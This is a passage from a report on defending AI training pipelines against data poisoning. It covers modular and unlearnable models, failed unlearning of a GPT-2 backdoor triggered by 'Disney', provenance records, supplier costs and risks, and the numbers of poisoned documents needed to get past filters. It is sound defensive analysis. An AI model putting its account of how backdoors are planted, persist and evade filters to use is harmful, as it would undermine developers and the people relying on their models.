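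The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When the researchers switched off the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. Keeping the datasets apart did reduce performance. In a smaller version with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5 but used about twice as much computation.

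Modules would also make it much easier to identify a bad supplier. A developer with one module per supplier could switch the modules off one at a time and repeat the test after each, without retraining. However, a removed supplier might still slightly affect the router, because the best version of FlexOlmo tunes the router for all the modules together, using public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. Skipping this tuning avoids the problem and lowers the average score only to 51.3.

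Nobody can switch off the public model at the centre of FlexOlmo, so a backdoor learned from its web text would remain. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether removing a module removes a backdoor, though it should if the backdoor came only from that module's data. A follow-up, *FlexMoRE* (2026), replaced some full-size modules with much smaller ones and matched or improved the results on most tests with a third of the memory.

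Separate modules become impractical with millions of sources. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model that instead gives sources overlapping sets of neurons. Each layer has 500 shared neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. Each source gets a random 100 from the pool, which are active when the model trains on that source. Facts found in only one source tend to be stored in its 100 neurons, and facts repeated across sources in the shared ones.

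Researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Switching off an article's neurons made the model forget most facts found only in that article and left facts from related articles almost intact, much as retraining without the article did. A backdoor planted by one supplier might be just as easy to switch off, but the published experiments tested removing knowledge, not backdoors. If two suppliers planted the same backdoor, the model might store it in the shared neurons, where it would remain after both suppliers' own neurons were switched off.

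### Unlearning poisoned data

If a developer has already trained an ordinary model, it can try machine unlearning, which adjusts the model to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data. This would take far less compute than retraining if it worked.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They told each method exactly which examples were poisoned and let it use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. In one test, they poisoned 1,250 of 50,000 small photos in order to make an image classifier less accurate:

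| Treatment | Accuracy on clean test photos |
|---|---|
| None | 69.62% |
| Retraining without the poisoned photos | 89.24% |
| Training further on the clean photos | 86.69% |
| Imitating the old model on clean photos but not on poisoned ones | 84.15% |
| Training only the last three layers further | 63.80% |
| Retraining the last three layers from scratch | 43.26% |
| Reversing the training on the poisoned photos | 10% |

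Further training on clean photos recovered most of the lost accuracy. But it typically failed when the attacker wanted the model to get particular inputs wrong and behave normally otherwise. This is dangerous because the validation score can look fine after the repair while the hidden fault remains.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews and planted a backdoor triggered by the word "Disney". None of the methods fully removed the backdoor. Retraining the last layers ruined the model's classification of ordinary reviews, while the attack still worked every time.

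Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on much simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of clean ones, so there is more to undo. They also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so training on more clean data doesn't push them back.

Other results are more encouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that selective synaptic dampening could remove a simple image backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. The method weakens the parameters that matter much more to the poisoned examples than to the rest. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues tried selective synaptic dampening on their own attacks, it failed even though they had identified every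 poisoned example. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on mislabelled images and on backdoors, and found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as getting rapidly worse when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad data. It isn't clear how well unlearning would work on commercial language models, because most of these experiments used image classifiers and GPT-2 is far smaller than a commercial model.

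*Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can also design training data that makes some unlearning methods run much more slowly when a developer later tries to delete it. A developer that has a choice should therefore plan to retrain, or use a model designed for deletion, and treat unlearning as a stopgap.

### Records to keep from the start

All of this depends on knowing which data came from whom. Banerjee and Aarne call for auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. A developer would need at least these:

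| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The supplier of every item, and the subcontractor if known | Leaving out or deleting one supplier's data |
| The date and version of each delivery | Deleting only the deliveries that might be affected |
| A hash of each item as it arrived | Checking whether an item changed after delivery |
| A log of every change, filter and copy | Finding everything made from a bad item |
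| The items, order and settings used in each training run | Repeating a run with one supplier missing |

Keeping dated copies of each delivery can reduce how much good data a customer has to discard. If someone had found tampering after the Mercor breach, which began on 24 March, a customer with dated copies could have kept everything delivered before that date and compared later versions of the same files with the earlier ones.

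Hashes help distinguish a supplier's faults from the developer's own. If data with a bad label still matches the hash taken on arrival, the supplier delivered it that way. If it doesn't match, the data changed in the developer's systems, and dropping the supplier won't help. OWASP also recommends keeping external data in its own restricted area, which makes such changes less likely.

The log matters because bad data can spread. A developer might turn one example bought from supplier A into three, or use a model trained on A's data to write new examples. Deleting A's files would not remove these new examples. The NSA guidance recommends storing every lasting change as a new entry in a signed database that people can add to but not secretly rewrite. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate, and stop to investigate if the check fails.

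If suppliers A and B deliver the same item and the developer keeps one copy, its record should name both suppliers. Otherwise, the developer might delete A's data but keep a poisoned item because its record names only B.

A developer that pools its suppliers' data without labeling each item's source gives up most of these options. If it then learns that one of eight suppliers was compromised, it has to either search for the bad items one by one, and may miss some, or throw all the data away. Adding the labels when the data arrives takes little work, but they may be impossible to reconstruct after the developer has mixed, filtered and rewritten the data.

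## Costs, and when another defence is the better purchase

Recording which supplier delivered each item costs very little, but hiring another supplier can be expensive. The developer has to vet the company, negotiate a contract and pay for more data, and more outsiders see its plans. The expense makes sense if an undetected fault would do enough damage and the developer has no cheaper way to prevent it.

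### What an extra supplier costs

Leading AI companies each spend roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, according to ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), which cites Time magazine. If legal work and security checks cost $100,000 per supplier, the total for five suppliers would be $500,000. That is 0.05% of a $1 billion budget, but half the budget of a company that spends $1 million a year on data.

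Large orders also limit how many suppliers a smaller developer can use. 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers get quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a real person using software, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of a work task. Single orders worth 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) are common. If suppliers refuse much smaller orders, a developer with $3 million to spend can hire only two.

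Suppliers also need matching instructions and file formats. If a developer checks this by giving two suppliers the same 300 tasks at $1,500 each, the duplicate work costs $450,000.

Some specialists are scarce. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Two suppliers that need the same kind of lawyer may bid up the price, or they may hire the same people, in which case the developer pays for two suppliers without getting independent work. This overlap is easier to avoid with suppliers that have permanent staff, such as Handshake AI, which Huxiu reports employs about 800 experts full-time.

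Splitting an order can also lose a bulk discount, which at 5% on a $10 million order would be $500,000. But a buyer with a second supplier can threaten to move its business, which may bring the price down. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子, so it can't cut prices by more than a third without selling below cost. Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% next year, so a large customer could gain more from competition then.

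Suppliers that fail independently may charge more. Babich, Burnetas and Ritchken (2007), in *Competition and Diversification Effects in Supply Chains with Supplier Default Risk*, modelled a retailer buying from suppliers that might fail to deliver. When suppliers tend to fail together, a second one provides little insurance, so they compete mainly on price. When they fail independently, the retailer wants to buy some goods from each, so neither has to match the other's price. The modelled retailer can therefore prefer suppliers that fail together, because the lower price outweighs the extra risk. The model covers only missed deliveries, and a developer worried about contaminated data has more to lose from a joint failure, so it should be willing to pay more for independence.

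### False alarms from honest differences

As with the hospital models, a score can fall on a new supplier's questions even when nobody has made a mistake. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photos for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos that researchers use to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos. The models that did best on the old photos were still generally the best on the new ones.

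Small choices about which photos to include had a large effect on scores. The researchers showed each photo to online workers and recorded how many agreed that it contained the named object. For the main new test set, they tried to match the level of agreement in the original test set, and the average score fell by 11.7 points. It fell by about 3 points on a second set of photos with more agreement, and rose by about 2 on a third set of the photos with the most agreement.

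*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop to chance in the workers' answers. Only a few workers had looked at each photo, so some difficult photos got high agreement by luck, and the new test set was harder than it seemed. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. A developer that had treated the original drop as evidence of contamination would have blamed its training supplier for a flaw in how the test photos were chosen.

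A more recent example shows that careful matching can work. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K, a widely used public test, with their scores on about 1,200 new school maths problems written to match its difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones, but many leading models scored about the same on both sets. School arithmetic is easier to match than legal advice, where two good lawyers may disagree about what makes a question hard.

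A developer can also check whether a drop in score comes from the test by giving the same test to a reference model trained on neither supplier's data. Suppose the reference model scores 90% on questions held back from supplier A and 80% on questions from supplier B. If the new model scores 92% and 82%, the drop is probably because B's questions are harder. If it scores 92% and 70%, the extra drop needs another explanation. An older model trained on A's data is a poor reference, because it may have learned the same fault and so show the same drop.

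### What suppliers learn about the developer

A supplier has to know something about a developer's plans to do the work. An order for 10,000 tax questions shows that the developer wants its model to give better tax advice. The grading criteria show what the developer considers a good answer. Mercor's managers kept the client's name from Katya, but she and several hundred other workers could still see what kind of answers the chatbot was learning to write.

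If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of leaking this information, using five suppliers raises the chance of at least one leak to 22.6%. A leak does less damage if each supplier knows only part of the plan, such as only tax or only medicine. But voting works best when every supplier gets the same order, and then any one of them could reveal the whole plan. A separate validation supplier also learns how the developer measures success, which may interest a competitor more than some of the training data.

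Stolen data can be cheap. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that after the Mercor breach, someone allegedly offered the stolen files for $1 million without exclusive rights, while Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. It adds that outsiders did not know how much of the stolen material was training data.

Keeping the details of a developer's data filters secret also protects against poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this because an attacker who understands a filter can write poisoned examples that pass it. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters between teams, but warn that this makes the teams less productive and could make the filters worse. Suppliers need instructions and quality standards, but they rarely need to know how the developer searches for poison.

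### The dispute over Mercor's Chinese customers

Data suppliers can also work for a developer's competitors. In late August 2026, the New York Post reported that Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, which supply leading US developers, were also doing business with Chinese companies. Some of them also had US government contracts. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said suppliers that want government contracts shouldn't help Chinese companies on a Pentagon list develop AI. None of the four suppliers responded to the Post, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese report critical of McCaul. It cites a Forbes figure that about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from China.

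In November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine US data companies in connection with work for Chinese AI labs. It said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering practice tasks to Alibaba. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, a figure from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises both investigations and notes that the evidence varied by company.

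In early December, the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such customers but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue, and denied that Mercor had helped anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, which relays Forbes. The 1% and 2% figures may cover different periods. Even 2% of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 would be only about $12 million, so if the $500 million estimate is right, most of that money goes to other suppliers.

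Micro1 and Scale AI compete with Mercor, so they have a commercial reason to criticise it. None of these reports establishes that Mercor gave one customer's private files to another. But a supplier can pass on useful knowledge without copying files. EconoTimes notes that vendors may adapt or reuse practice tasks, and that Forbes described standardised datasets offered to several buyers. A developer that pays for a new kind of task may therefore be helping to fund tasks that its competitors can later buy.

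Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 to win customers, including Chinese developers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A US developer that objects could demand exclusive rights to its tasks or choose another supplier, but ChinaTalk's list included eight other US companies.

### Losing a supplier

A second supplier lets a developer keep getting data if it has to stop using the first. Several of Scale AI's customers faced this problem after Meta's investment in June 2025. According to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, they included OpenAI and Google, Scale's largest customer, and Google planned to leave because Meta's competitors feared that their plans would leak. A customer with no other supplier would have had to choose between risking a leak and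 stopping its projects.

The operations research paper *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies for Managing Supply Chain Disruption Risks* (Tomlin, 2006) compared keeping spare stock with buying from a second, more reliable supplier. For the same share of supplier downtime, frequent short interruptions favour stock, while rare long ones favour the second supplier.

A takeover or a serious breach is rare and can end a supplier relationship permanently, so the rule favours a second data supplier. However, training doesn't use up data, unlike the factory parts in most such models, so a developer that loses its supplier still has everything it has already bought. A backup supplier matters most when the developer constantly needs new data, such as people's judgments of its latest model's replies.

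The backup also has to be ready. If vetting takes three months, a developer can avoid that delay by vetting a second firm in advance and giving it small orders. If the validation supplier serves as the backup, the developer loses separate validation once that supplier starts providing training data. A developer that wants both a backup and separate validation therefore needs a third company.

### What separate validation is worth

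A developer can estimate the most it should pay for separate validation. Suppose one supplier would otherwise provide both datasets and could hide any contamination. By the earlier formula, separate validation with detection rate d then reduces the chance of undetected contamination by p(1 − p)d. If undetected contamination would cost L, the precaution is worth up to

p(1 − p)dL

With p = 5% and L = $100 million, this is about $4.3 million per period if d is 90%, and about $0.5 million if d is 10%. A developer worried mainly about backdoors should use a figure closer to the lower one, or even less if the trigger is rare.

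Detecting the fault doesn't save the full $100 million, because the developer still has to find the bad data and retrain the model. False alarms also cost money. In the earlier example, honest differences caused a warning 20% of the time when both suppliers were clean, which means a false alarm in about 18% of periods. This table assumes that each real fault costs $10 million to repair and each false alarm costs $2 million to investigate:

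| Detection rate | Value before other costs | After repair costs | After repair costs and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4.3 million | $3.8 million | $3.5 million |
| 50% | $2.4 million | $2.1 million | $1.8 million |
| 10% | $0.48 million | $0.43 million | $0.07 million |

With a 10% detection rate, only about $70,000 is left to pay for the validation data. If a false alarm delayed a release and cost $20 million instead of $2 million, false alarms would cost an average of $3.6 million per period, and separate validation would barely be worthwhile even with 90% detection. Better matching between suppliers can therefore be as valuable as better detection.

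The results also depend heavily on p, which a developer can only guess. If p is 1% instead of 5%, the $4.3 million falls to about $0.9 million. It also falls if the first supplier's own data would reveal most faults. If it would reveal 80%, switching to a separate supplier with 90% detection is worth only about $275,000.

### Other ways to spend the money

Separate validation works only if the test reveals the fault, whereas making the training supplier safer works against any kind of contamination. The table below compares several purchases under the same assumptions, excluding repair costs and false alarms. The effects of audits, signatures and limits on the model are illustrative guesses.

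| Purchase | Assumed effect | Value if tests detect 90% of faults | Value if tests detect 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from another supplier | That supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised | $4.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Validation data made in-house | The in-house data has a 1% chance of being compromised | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Closer audits of the training supplier | Its chance of being compromised falls from 5% to 2% | $3 million | $3 million |
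| Signed delivery records | They prevent a fifth of compromises | $1 million | $1 million |
| Limits on what the model can do | The loss from a fault falls by half | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

If tests detect 90% of faults, audits are worth more than separate validation only if they cut the supplier's risk from 5% to below about 0.7%. If tests detect 10%, cutting it to 4.5% is enough. Audits are therefore likely to be the better purchase against backdoors, while separate validation is better against common labelling mistakes.

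Audits make separate validation data less valuable. Once audits have reduced the training supplier's risk to 2%, validation data from another supplier, with a 90% detection rate, is worth about $1.7 million instead of $4.3 million.

In-house validation data is worth only about $0.2 million more than an outside supplier's if the two outside suppliers are independent. The advantage grows to about $0.6 million if 10% of each supplier's compromises also affect the other and the in-house team doesn't share the same weakness. The team could share it if the developer recruits freelance lawyers for its own test, since some of them may already write training answers for its supplier.

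The cost depends on the work. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that contractors on a large Mercor project earned $21 an hour until November 2025, when the company ended the project and offered similar work at $16. At $21 an hour and a minute per photo, having three people label each of 10,000 photos would cost $10,500 in wages. Writing 500 legal questions and answers would cost $600,000 if a lawyer on $400 an hour spent two hours on each and another at the same rate spent an hour checking it. A supplier that passes two-thirds of its revenue to its workers would charge about $900,000 for the same legal work, but the developer would not have to recruit and manage the lawyers.

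Some Chinese developers already make much of their own data. bayesiansapien (2026), a collection of notes on the AI industry, quotes an observer of these companies who found the data for sale relatively poor and thought it was often better to build practice tasks in-house. In-house work also reveals less to outsiders, but researchers at these companies spend a good deal of their own time on it, which takes them away from other projects.

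Audits can be cheap if the developer chooses items at random. In the Chinese fraud described earlier, the contractors could polish the first 5% of an order because they knew where the buyer would look. If 1% of a delivery is bad, a random sample of 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one bad item. At half an hour each, a $400-an-hour lawyer could review 300 answers for $60,000. To have the same chance of finding one of 250 poisoned examples in a delivery of 100,000, the developer would have to review about 1,200 items. If the 250 were in a dataset of 100 million documents, it would have to review about 1.2 million. Reviewers also have to recognise bad examples, which they can't do when the contamination is a trait hidden in a list of numbers.

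Signed delivery records are worth adopting early because they cost little. Banerjee and Aarne want suppliers to be able to offer more proof than a signature, such as an auditable record of everyone who handled the data, but say such methods need further research.

Limiting what a model can do, for instance by requiring a person to approve payments, reduces the damage from a fault that every other defence has missed. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend monitoring models in use and running them in isolated environments. These measures can protect against a secret loyalty without first finding it, as long as the monitoring detects the harmful action.

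### How good a filter has to be

A developer can also use software to find and remove poison in training data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate such a filter would have to be for a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens of text. They assume that 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens in total, are enough to create a backdoor, as in the experiments on much smaller models.

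If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to submit about 25,000 for 250 to get through. That is about 29 million tokens, or 0.000029% of the training text. If the filter catches 99.9%, the attacker needs 250,000 documents, or 0.00029% of the text. Someone with one small website would struggle to place that many, but a large supplier could do it easily.

This calculation favours the filter because it assumes the filter never removes clean data. If it wrongly removed 1% of clean text, the developer would lose about a trillion tokens, or roughly 3,500 clean tokens for each poisoned one in the 99.9% example. The calculation also assumes the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document, which isn't true if the attacker can test documents against a copy of it.

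The same arithmetic is much more favourable to filtering for the smaller datasets that developers buy for fine-tuning. Suppose a supplier delivers 50,000 examples and a backdoor needs 250 poisoned ones. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned examples, the supplier would have to poison 25,000, half of the delivery. If the filter removes 99.9%, the supplier would have to poison 250,000, five times as many as it delivers. Even if 25 poisoned examples were enough, the supplier would have to poison 2,500 to get them past the 99% filter, and a random check would probably notice poison in 5% of the delivery.

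These catch rates are hard to achieve against an attacker who disguises the poison, as the *Phantom Transfer* experiments showed. Banerjee and Aarne suggest adding known bad examples to the data to check that a filter still catches them. If the filter misses 10 of 1,000 such examples, its catch rate is about 99%, but only for the kinds of poison the developer thought to include.

### Which arrangement suits which developer

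A frontier laboratory, one of the companies building the most capable models, can usually afford several suppliers and often needs them to keep its data supply from being interrupted. It should audit each supplier, keep each one's data separate enough that it can be removed, and buy validation data from a company that has no part in its training. If undetected contamination could cost $1 billion, separate validation would be worth up to $4.8 million per period even if it detected only 10% of cases, before subtracting the costs of repairs and false alarms. The laboratory should also have its own staff write secret tests for backdoors and hidden loyalties. For pretraining text from the web, it has to rely more on filters, tests and limits on the finished model.

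A firm fine-tuning an existing model for its own business will often do better with one carefully audited supplier and a validation set written by its own staff. If undetected contamination would cost an accounting firm $2 million, separate validation that detects 90% of contamination is worth at most about $86,000, less than the $100,000 assumed earlier for vetting another supplier. The firm's accountants could instead write 300 questions based on their real work, which would cost $30,000 at an hour per question and $100 an hour. The firm should also filter and sample the data it buys, since both methods work well on small datasets.

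The accounting firm's bigger risk may be the model it started with, because it had no control over that model's training. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and have employees check one system's work with another. The firm could do the same for important decisions and require an accountant's approval when the two models disagree.

A small team using public data has no supplier to negotiate with and can't audit the people who wrote the data. It can choose a widely used dataset, download a fixed version and compare its hash with the publisher's. If the dataset is a list of web links, the team should look for a version with a hash for each item, which would show whether a new owner of an expired domain has changed a photo. For validation, the team could label 500 photos from another source by hand, which would take a little over eight hours at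 a minute each. A set of that size would expose a serious labelling error but would probably miss a backdoor, so the team shouldn't let the model take dangerous actions without a person's approval.
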